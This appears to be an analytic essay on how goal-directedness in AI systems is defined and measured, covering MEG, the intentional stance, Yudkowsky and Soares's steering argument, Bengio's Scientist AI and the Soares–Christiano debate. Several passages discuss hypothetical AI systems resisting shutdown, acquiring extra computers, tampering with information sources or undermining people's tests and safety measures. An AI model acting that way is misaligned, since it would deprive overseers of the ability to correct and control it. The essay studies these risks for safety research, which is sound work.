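The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as the one that always finds it. The second step covers every level of success, including the lowest. The policy for that level has a negative β and always moves away from the cheese, so it predicts the avoiding mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense for a measure of how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, since consistently missing the cheese takes as much precision as consistently finding it. They add that anyone who prefers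 a signed score can make it negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

A minus sign would still leave the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. A mouse that hates cheese and a mouse that loves it but always makes the wrong move would both score −0.69.

The score doesn't depend on the units of utility. Those units caused trouble for attempts to put utilities into Yudkowsky's formula. Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged. An older method from inverse reinforcement learning effectively keeps β at 1, so it would predict an 88 per cent chance that the mouse goes for the cheese when the utilities are +1 and −1, and a 98 per cent chance when they are +2 and −2, although the preferences are identical.

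When nobody knows what a system might be pursuing, researchers can choose some variables, search all the utility functions that depend on them, and keep the score of the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. This method is open to Hanson's objection that any behaviour fits some set of preferences. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the variables and using only the states that result. If the actions are included, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. They therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very insightful.

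The safeguard does little in a one-move grid, because turning left and ending up on the left are the same thing there. A mouse that wants the left-hand square and a mouse that mechanically turns left both score 0.69. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to start each mouse to the left of its supposed target and see whether it turns right.

MEG can't always distinguish a final goal from a step towards it either. If the mouse's moves can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the best score for that state is at least as high as the best score for the outcome. Researchers can therefore find evidence that a system is aiming at something without waiting for a distant outcome, but they may not learn its final aim.

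### Learning a goal from the best prediction

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts at one end of the top row and has to reach the goal square at the other end without entering the cliff squares between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

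They first scored policies that made a mistake on 10 to 90 per cent of moves. As mistakes became more common, the score for the real reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the highest score found by searching other utility functions fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. A measure of goal-directedness should fall in this way. But even at the lowest rate of mistakes, the best utility function from the search scored more than ten times as high as the real reward.

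The second experiment shows how such a gap can arise. The researchers widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and worked out the best policy for each version. The real reward scored 37.8 with one goal square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as the goal widened. A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was optimizing for it. The scores from the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares therefore predicted the policy better than the real reward did.

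The preference ordering that best predicts a system's behaviour can differ from the one that produced it. The researchers knew which reward had produced each policy because they had used it to calculate the policy, but an observer who knew only the behaviour and trusted the best prediction would have attributed a narrower goal to the system.

The search can also miss the best function. With a single goal square, it found a score of 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the real reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that its results are only lower bounds. They also note that the method requires access to the environment to try out different policies, and that it may take too much computation for large problems. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different parts of the grid.

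Skill also affects the results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models made fewer optimal moves in larger and more cluttered grids, which could equally reflect poorer navigation or a weaker goal.

### Missing cheese, a stone and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it is applied to. Much of their argument consists of variations on the mouse example.

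If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than another for getting cheese. A mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches every corner, and MEG gives both zero. MEG is also zero if a stone, which can't move, replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard treat these as technical problems that are easy to fix. They accept that MEG may already deal with the stone, because it gives zero for any outcome a system can't affect.

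A zero means that the test produced no evidence, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. These cases therefore don't show that there is no right answer. Putting some cheese in the grid would fix the test for the mouse. The stone would score zero in any grid, and for the stone that is the right answer.

Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It may want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later or just stop feeling hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one can always add another condition to a goal, such as a time limit on a tennis player's goal of winning a match. They see no general way to tell which version a system is pursuing.

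Further tests can settle many of these questions, such as offering the mouse cream cheese, or cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. Tests can't settle all of them, and some may have no answer, because a mouse that has never met cream cheese may have nothing in its brain that determines whether cream cheese counts. So "it wants cheese" is vague in some cases, but it still describes the first mouse in the table better than "it wants to end up on the left", which doesn't predict that mouse's behaviour at all.

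The second mouse causes a different problem because MEG assumes that one system makes decisions and everything else follows fixed probabilities. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival heading away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle this, but only with further assumptions, such as whether the mice are cooperating, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

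This is a serious practical limit, because AI systems increasingly deal with people and with each other. But a quantity that is hard to compute can still have a definite value. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent, though they suspect the modelling framework is inadequate.

They are no more hopeful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The program did no better than chance, and they concluded that "Goals are not directly encoded."

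The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, and running a network on examples from both tasks would normally show which one it had learned. The weights therefore contain the information that the program failed to extract. The result does support Rajcic and Søgaard's weaker claim that networks can do the same task with very different weights. Sorting points into groups is also a doubtful example of having a goal.

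Their point about what a mouse represents is stronger. A mouse may learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. An observer says that it is after cheese, but the mouse ranks yellow things first. A piece of yellow plastic would reveal this difference between the attributed ordering and the held ordering. They also cite research in which the brains of mice tracked progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself. That is evidence against an explicit picture of the goal, but a record of progress still orders situations by how far along they are, and if it guides the mouse, it is a modest held ordering.

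Rajcic and Søgaard's recommendations are milder than their title suggests. They want researchers to state their modelling assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions suit the case, but they don't claim that the measures are fundamentally misguided. They also suggest studying how groups of AI systems behave in realistic simulations. The researchers they criticise had already warned that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables.

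### A broken thermostat

Abel and colleagues illustrate their claim about reference frames with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. An observer can say that this is the thermostat's goal, and can equally say that a rock's goal is to roll down a hill or to convince everyone that it is a rock. They say that the choice of a principle for dismissing such goals is arbitrary.

A system's MEG score depends on the goal it is measured against. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and a thermostat can only turn the heating on or off. A working thermostat scores 0.69 for keeping the room near 20°C. One that is stuck on "on" scores zero for that goal, but 0.69 for keeping the heating on. These scores match those of the cheese-seeking mouse and the always-left mouse.

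If only the thermostat's setting is stuck at 20°C, whether it is goal-directed depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The dial alone never responds to anything, but the dial, a temperature sensor and a working boiler together will bring the room back to 20°C after someone opens a window. Anyone can check both claims. The question "Is the thermostat goal-directed?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the system, but this doesn't mean that the completed questions have no right answers.

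*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a similar reply to the worry that goals are only a matter of interpretation, arguing that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit. The paper also acknowledges that a high score shows only that *some* objective fits the behaviour well, not that a particular objective is the system's own.

The choice of frame doesn't have to be arbitrary, because people usually ask about goals for a reason. Someone who wants to know whether a machine will resist being switched off should include the state of its switch among the variables. But nobody can include a variable they haven't thought of, so a system could get a low score while pursuing something outside the chosen variables.

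*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* tries to avoid reference frames by classifying how systems process information. Class I systems have no memory and react only to their current input. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Class III systems have rules that change as a result of the system's own activity, and only systems in this class can be agents.

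This condition doesn't involve goals. A finished chess program with fixed rules would fail it, even though the program ranks a win above a draw and chooses its moves accordingly. The classification also seems to depend on how someone models the system. The paper lists classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also switches between on and off. The difference may be whether the model includes the thermostat's memory of its last setting.

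### Beliefs chosen to fit

The always-left mouse scores zero for getting cheese partly because the model is built on the assumption that the mouse knows where the cheese is. If the mouse believes the cheese is always on the left, it is trying to get the cheese every time. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the destination. An observer who assumed the map was right would misjudge the drone's goal. Levine lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things AI safety still needs from mathematicians.

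In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer chooses together a belief about the system's surroundings, which may be false, and a goal, which is an event that counts as success, and attributes both to the system. This interpretation is permissible if, given that belief, the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success happens at least once.

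Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, every behaviour is equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter requirement, that the system's behaviour must be the *only* best one. They prove that a system can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history.

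To prove that every deterministic system meets the requirement, the theorist credits the system with the belief that doing anything other than what it actually does would make success impossible. Random behaviour can't meet the requirement, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is best, then each of those behaviours is equally good.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether a test can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle. Orseau and colleagues had expected agents to behave in some special way that a test could look for.

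The theorem rules out any test that checks only whether at least one combination of beliefs and goals fits. Orseau and colleagues' test compares how well different descriptions fit, and it can still distinguish a triangle that runs in circles from one that heads for a balloon because the observer allows only four goals and assumes that the triangle knows its way around the grid. Without such restrictions, the circling triangle could be an agent that believes circling is its only chance of reaching its goal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent in this way would rarely be useful, but they can't yet show within their framework which interpretations are better.

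Their work also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose a system's first move has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, which takes it to room X. If the move fails, the system ends up in room Y. The rooms look the same, and the system doesn't know whether it has succeeded. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B brings success in Y. The system needs to succeed only once, and if it is in X it already has, so it should choose B.

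At this point the system has good reason to think it is probably in X, but someone who began watching now and assumed that it still needed a success would conclude that it thought it was probably in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always keep an interpretation consistent by updating the attributed beliefs as though success had not happened yet. These beliefs explain the behaviour, but they needn't match the system's evidence.

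### Looking for beliefs inside the system

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a test that depends on a system's inner workings. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the decision-maker can't see the whole situation and has to estimate it from clues. They assume the observer knows how inputs change the system's internal states. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state, then checks whether the belief changes after every input as Bayes' rule requires and whether every output is the best action for some goal, given the current belief.

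In one example, based on a decision problem from the 1970s, a machine stores a single number between 0 and 1, which an observer interprets as the probability that a hidden condition holds. A fixed formula changes the number after each input. The machine gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is higher. The number changes exactly as a rational estimate of that probability would, and the output is always the best one for the problem.

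An invented story is less likely to pass this test, because carelessly chosen beliefs will usually break Bayes' rule at the next input. The beliefs must be consistent, but they needn't be true. There is much less evidence in the machine for the goal than for the beliefs. The machine never observes the rewards, and Biehl and Virgo say that the hidden conditions and the goal need to exist only "in the mathematical sense". In the example, the threshold of 0.1188 came from weighing rewards in advance. The machine stores that threshold and a number that behaves like a belief, but no ranking of outcomes. The ordering is part of the observer's interpretation, and Biehl and Virgo accordingly define an agent as the system and its interpretation together.

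MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG more directly to a neural network's inner workings by using its hidden states as the variables. Researchers could then look for a utility function over those states that predicts what the network does. Even a good prediction would not show that the states cause the behaviour. Testing that would require an experiment like rewriting the memory of Flint's robot.

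## Intelligence as prediction and steering in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, define intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the book's larger argument that current training methods will probably produce machines with strange drives, which the machines will pursue persistently enough to disempower or destroy humanity.

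A page of the book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines and hamster muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of intelligence, which is predicting and steering, counts as intelligent. The stock market does the predicting in one narrow domain, since today's share prices are a decent guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish does the steering in another.

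### Scoring predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares think that predictions have an objective score because there is only one reality to check them against, but the scoring rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue and a 20 per cent chance that it is grey. If its reward is the probability it gave to the true colour, an honest answer earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Claiming to be certain of blue earns an average of 0.8, so the AI learns to exaggerate its confidence.

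Rewarding the logarithm of the probability fixes this. The honest answer now averages −0.50, claiming 90 per cent averages −0.54, and claiming certainty brings an infinite penalty the first time the sky is grey. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether one treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

Two minds with the same information should therefore make increasingly similar predictions as they improve. Any system that gets good at predicting the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, not plaid. If a system still makes mistakes, more data and computing power may correct them.

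Unlike prediction, steering has what the supplement calls a "free parameter", the destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite results. Judging how well Alice and Bob order pizza requires knowing that Alice hates pineapple and Bob likes it. Stockfish can steer almost any game against a human to checkmate, but skill at steering does not make checkmate the right destination. More computing power would therefore make an AI better at reaching its destination without making that destination one people would choose.

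Yudkowsky's 2008 formula already needed a preference ordering, but he described the ordering as belonging to the optimization process. In their 2025 book, he and Soares say explicitly that skill doesn't determine the ordering. They also separate out prediction, a part of intelligence that anyone can score without knowing what the system prefers.

The separation isn't perfect, because a predictor with limited computing power will do better on some questions than on others, and the scoring rule doesn't determine which questions matter most. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) whose designers weight one category twice as heavily as another. The paper counts this weighting as a preference, although the program only predicts.

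### Whether a free parameter needs a value

Every piece of string has some length, even though nothing about string in general determines which length. A car can go anywhere, but it doesn't always have a destination. When it is parked, it has no destination, rather than an unknown one.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this point in a footnote, where they remark that one can teach people to drive no matter where they hope to go. Driving skill can therefore exist before anyone has chosen a destination. Similarly, the generals they discuss keep their skill in peacetime, when they have no war to win, and a new government may order them to fight a former ally. Stockfish plays for checkmate in every game because its programmers made that its aim, but between games it isn't steering anything.

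A defender of the book could reply, plausibly, that whatever is steering at a given moment must be steering somewhere, so a machine has a destination while it works on a task. But the user may have supplied that destination. The book's warning requires a destination that the user didn't choose or that remains after the task ends, and the free-parameter argument doesn't show that a machine will have one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this separately, claiming that building AIs that can do impressive things tends to make them "want" things. *Resources for Chapter 3* uses "want" to mean only that the AIs behave as though they want things.

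### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes

The supplement supports the division between beliefs and goals with a theorem about someone who can rank gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s.

Suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza best, plain cheese second, and pineapple least, and she can choose between plain cheese for certain and a gamble that gives her either pepperoni or pineapple. If she doesn't mind which she takes when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of pepperoni, then plain cheese has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where pineapple is 0 and pepperoni is 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if Alice's rankings meet a few conditions, such as never forming a circle, she will always choose as if she were maximizing her average utility.

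The theorem therefore assumes preferences and gives a way to express them as numbers. It can't be used to show that a machine has preferences. Even something indifferent between all gambles satisfies the conditions, with a utility of zero for everything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the odds as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived beliefs as well as utilities from choices, but he too started with preferences.

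In Yudkowsky and Soares's summary of the theorem, "any entity pursuing some outcomes over others" must be either inefficient or well described by a set of beliefs and a utility function. The summary is fair and states the assumption openly.

They illustrate this with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they must be sour. If the fox later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, he has been inefficient, because he should have paid if he wanted the grapes and shouldn't have jumped if he didn't. An observer could still call him efficient by saying that he wanted grapes at noon but not at one o'clock. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by asking for a utility function that is simple and doesn't change with time, which is much the same remedy Yudkowsky gave Hanson in 2008.

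The fox already wants grapes when the story begins, so the story doesn't explain where preferences come from either. Yudkowsky and Soares still conclude that a mind that does any nontrivial task very effectively is in some sense doing both belief-like and preference-like work. This is plausible because a task comes with a standard of success, but as with Legg and Hutter's measure, that standard may come from whoever set the task rather than from the mind doing it.

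### Whether a machine can only predict

A machine that did nothing but make superb predictions would be intelligent without steering towards anything. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such a machine offers a way to build a trustworthy superintelligence. One can describe a well-functioning mind as a set of predictions plus a direction of steering, but real AIs needn't contain a separate part for each.

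They also argue that good prediction takes work that involves steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires discovering new physics, which means designing and running experiments. A researcher who realises halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. Even without experiments, a thinker has to choose what to think about and in what order.

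In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book for the magazine Reason, Neil Chilson (2026) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes steering, he writes, then every sufficiently intelligent system is a "world-shaping agent" by definition, and the alignment problem becomes a tautology. He points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps predicts journey times but can't clear the traffic.

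This objection says that Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim true by definition. It would succeed if they relied only on their definition, but in the supplement they let readers define intelligence however they like, and their argument about experiments is a claim about what prediction requires. That argument would be equally strong or weak without the word "intelligence".

Chilson also argues that the argument about experiments shows only that some predictions require a system to act. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but that doesn't mean it can control the weather.

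This reply is sound but limited. Launching a weather balloon is a kind of steering, but it is far from taking over the world. However, anyone who makes this reply concedes that the most accurate predictors will act, and their makers will be competing on accuracy.

Chilson's description of current AI is weaker. He writes that language models have no goals and that the parts of AI agents that plan and set goals rely on traditional, interpretable techniques. But developers typically give the language models themselves goals through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out.

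Reason's review also offers markets as a counterexample. Markets predict scarcity and steer resources, nobody fully understands or controls them, and they have made people richer. This shows that something can meet the definition without being a catastrophe. But a market's steering comes from human buyers and sellers who each want things for themselves, so its record is little guide to a machine that steers toward an outcome no human chose.

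### A goal as an arbitrary choice

The most developed plan for a machine that only predicts is the "Scientist AI" that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would take a question and a possible answer, and estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

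The paper defines a goal-directed agent as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Having a goal thus means making an arbitrary choice between that goal and its opposite. A machine estimating a probability makes no such choice, because the data and the initial assumptions determine the correct answer.

This is very close to the free-parameter argument. Both sides think data can settle a prediction but not a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers will struggle to give a machine the right goal, while Bengio and his colleagues conclude that developers should try to build a machine without one.

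Because the choice is arbitrary, a system can't work it out again each time and has to store it. Bengio and his colleagues infer that a goal requires a persistent state. Their Scientist AI would therefore answer each question with no memory of earlier ones.

A goal could still be stored elsewhere in a system after its memory is wiped. A chess program that forgets each position as soon as it has moved still plays to win, because its goal is in its code. A neural network's weights also stay the same from one question to the next, so training could leave a goal in them. Forgetting makes it harder for a system to carry out a long plan, although according to the paper, a hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in the question.

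Much therefore depends on training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a rule called consequence invariance, under which nothing in the training process may depend on how the machine's predictions affect the world. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also forbids developers from releasing several versions and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors, since that version might have made the world easier to predict.

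Goals can also enter a model through human writing. People write to persuade, flatter and deceive, and a model that learns to continue their sentences may learn to do the same. The proposed remedy is to label the training data with its sources. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone flooding the internet with the claim that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, but a model trained on statements of the form "this person wrote that the Earth is flat" would learn something about the people who write it.

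Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Among predictors that fit the training data about equally well, some share would be dangerous before training. The probability is at most that share multiplied by the factor by which training could raise the share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

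It is hard to show that both numbers are small. The argument for a small share is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging dangerous actions to be safe. The argument for a small factor is that training never rewards such errors for their consequences. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither number comes from measurements of a trained system. Bengio and colleagues also give requirements for labelling the data but no finished method for doing it. They describe the behavioural sign of intention as reliably producing an outcome that "unaimed behavior" would almost never reach, which is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 idea of optimization.

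### Predictions that come true because someone made them

When a prediction affects its own outcome, more than one prediction can be correct. Suppose savers trust a machine's forecasts about their bank. If it predicts that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be perfectly accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the machine makes, but its choice determines what happens to the bank.

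*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking the machine what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the choice, but the savers will see the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't may be of little use to them.

The 2026 proposals instead rely on predicting what would happen after each answer the machine might give. Bengio and colleagues would use separate, inspectable code to choose among the answers that would prove correct. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that commits least about the future, and they acknowledge that making these hypothetical predictions accurate is an open problem. The designers still have to choose a rule for cases where several answers would prove correct, but they do so openly.

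### Who runs the experiments

Bengio and his colleagues answer the argument about experiments by proposing that people run the experiments. The Scientist AI would keep a list of competing theories and suggest experiments likely to distinguish between them. If two equally likely theories predict opposite results with certainty, an experiment that tests them is expected to yield one bit of information. If one theory instead gives a result a 90 per cent chance and the other gives it 10 per cent, the experiment is expected to yield about half a bit.

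Ranking experiments by how informative they are is itself a preference ordering, and the part of the system that suggests experiments would have it. The 2025 paper warns that the AI might propose tampering with the source of the information. It recommends excluding such tampering from the experiments considered and using another copy of the system to screen out harmful experiments.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a more passive machine. If two theories fit all the past data equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages their predictions, with no drive to find out which is right. On a question where the theories disagree completely, its estimate will stay at 50 per cent for ever, while a rival that runs an experiment to test them will soon be nearly certain.

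That is a disadvantage, but it doesn't make the passive machine a bad predictor by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. They say good predictors converge when they start with the same information, and an experiment changes that information. Given its data, 50 per cent is the best answer the passive machine could give. If people then run the experiment and add the result to its data, it can predict the outcome as confidently as the other machine without steering anything.

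The arrangement would probably be slower than letting an AI run its own laboratory, so competitors might not accept it. Bengio and colleagues raise this worry and reply that ordinary code, under explicit rules, can search databases and call other tools on the predictor's behalf. This explains how such a system could gather information, but it isn't evidence that the system would keep up with AIs trained to act for themselves.

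### Steering one's own reasoning

The argument about choosing what to think is harder to avoid, because people can't make those choices for a machine that thinks quickly. A program looking for a proof has to choose which step to try next, so it ranks the possible steps. That ranking is a held ordering because it causes the program's behaviour.

The program ranks lines of reasoning, though. It can rank a promising lemma above an unpromising one without ranking any state of the outside world above another. Deep Blue's ranking similarly covered only positions on the board.

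Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superhuman predictor working on a proof would also predict that more computers would help it finish and that someone switching it off would prevent it from finishing. But it would try to acquire computers only if it treated acquiring them as one of its options and judged its options by whether the proof eventually gets finished. A proof-search program that only compares the next steps does neither. A system that developers trained to finish long projects by any available means might do both, so whether a system would seek more computers depends on what the training rewards and which actions it allows.

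Fornasiere and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of steering by dividing the machine into two parts. A "generator" proposes hypotheses and arguments, which may be misleading or self-serving. An "estimator" assigns them probabilities, and the generator cannot act without its approval. This is like letting an untrustworthy mathematician suggest proofs to a reliable checker. The generator can be allowed to steer, provided that the estimator is neutral and can recognise bad arguments from a generator at least as ingenious as itself.

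Even a perfectly neutral predictor would contain much of what an agent needs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could ask it what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The predictor would then be steering towards a goal the user had chosen. Bengio has since come to see this as an opportunity as well as a danger. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with him, reports that he now believes developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, though critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice or arrive in time to matter.

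## Whether success at long tasks implies wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that impressive AIs will tend to want things goes back to a blog post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (Soares, 2023). Language models could already do a great deal without seeming to want anything, and some people asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long projects, such as large feats of engineering or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long projects were more or less the same fact.

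### Wanting as persistence

Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about its feelings or inner workings. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

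Any long project in the real world runs into surprises, and a system that switched targets after each surprise would rarely reach its original one. A system that reliably finishes long projects must therefore keep returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting. He calls the link almost tautological, and writes that to imagine success at long tasks without more wanting is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

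One apparent exception is a machine that works everything out beforehand and then follows a fixed list of instructions. Soares addressed this in an earlier comment, which a reader quoted. Suppose a biologist plans twelve experiments in a row, each with ten possible results. A plan that covers every case needs a trillion branches, and the planner must also interpret results that will never occur and develop any new theories they would require. A biologist who waits for each result has to interpret only twelve. Soares therefore describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan.

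Chess programs can't list all their moves before the game for the same reason. If someone asks an AI for a complete plan for a hard project, it can fail, recommend putting a reasoner in charge during the project, or ask for constant updates and recommend one step at a time. In the last two cases, something has to react to events as they happen, and Soares says that whatever does the reacting is what needs the right target.

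### From a rock to a beaver

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps this sense of "want", and "The Road to Wanting", a page of its online supplement, develops it from simpler cases. A rock rolling downhill doesn't behave as if it wants to be lower, because it stops in the first ravine it meets. An object that kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom would be behaving as if it wanted to be lower.

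A thermostat adds measurement and correction. It turns the heating on below 70°F and the air conditioning on above 74°F, which keeps the house between the two in most weather. It doesn't need to represent the temperature as a number, since a strip of two metals that bends as it warms can trip both switches. But it can't predict, search for alternatives or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep the heating on however hot the house gets.

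The digger wasp example adds learning from failure, though only some wasps show it. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and Fabre reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and pulled the cricket straight in.

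A beaver can probably predict what its actions will do and set itself smaller goals. It may picture how more twigs would stop a leak, go to fetch some, find that they are rotten, and look for twigs of a different colour. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing about beavers, and that the quicker wasp may only have had slightly better reflexes.

At each step the system can overcome more kinds of obstacles. The page compares a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can find a route between any two places. Evolution kept favouring small improvements of this kind long before it produced humans, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to favour them too.

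The series also goes further than Soares's 2023 definition, which concerned only behaviour. By the last step, the animal has something inside it that predicts and evaluates outcomes, so it holds a preference ordering. This seems a plausible account of how a system becomes good at varied tasks. However, the animals all came with their targets and can't be given new ones on request, whereas the driver with the map can go wherever a passenger asks.

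### Christiano's objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this objection in the comments under Soares's post. He imagined a model that gives good answers to the question "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" The user can ask again after every setback, so the model doesn't need a plan for every contingency. If the user connects it to tools that carry out its suggestions, it will often achieve X despite obstacles. By Soares's definition, it wants X. But if the user asks about Y instead, it may plan just as well for Y. It serves whatever goal it is given, as a high scorer on Legg and Hutter's measure does, and needn't have one of its own.

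Christiano says that arguments for AI risk rely "pretty crucially" on people being unable to control what an AI wants and unable to test it. Someone who can change the goal by typing a different prompt is not in that position. He thought that the argument got most of its force from running together two claims:

- If someone uses an AI to achieve a long task, then the overall system wanted to achieve that task, by definition.
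- If an AI wants something, it will undermine people's tests and safety measures.

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to get her to Rome, and the agent finds a train when her flight is cancelled. In the sense used in the first claim, the agent wants her to reach Rome. If she then decides to go to Vienna instead, its success with the train gives no reason to think that it will hide her new ticket or keep booking hotels in Rome. The second claim is plausible only for an AI that holds on to a goal against its user's wishes, and finding the train did not show that the agent would do this.

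Christiano called the move from the near-tautology to the prediction about sabotage a "sleight of hand". The near-tautology is true because Soares defined "want" broadly, but that broad definition also means it gives little support to the prediction. The five-step argument has the same fault, with "intelligent" in place of "want".

Christiano thought AIs could have dangerous wants, and he expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but he attributed this to training. A system that gets high rewards in many different situations is likely to want reward, or something that consistently went with reward during training. He considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim. In his view, the length of a task matters little, and every new language model provides some evidence.

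Christiano also asked Soares to name a task that AIs wouldn't be able to do until they wanted things. Foreshadowing seemed to him a poor example, since a writer can decide on the ending, note it down and then plant hints. He suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

### Whose wanting it is

Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended Soares by taking the claims one at a time. An AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be "super safe", he wrote, but it would still want something. Soares's title was only about wanting, and whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want is a separate question.

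On this reading, the post doesn't equivocate, but it claims less. Christiano replied that if Soares meant only this, he would have been clearer if he had shown examples of language-model agents achieving goals and warned that such agents would become frightening if their goals conflicted with people's. Kokotajlo said he already gave almost exactly this pitch.

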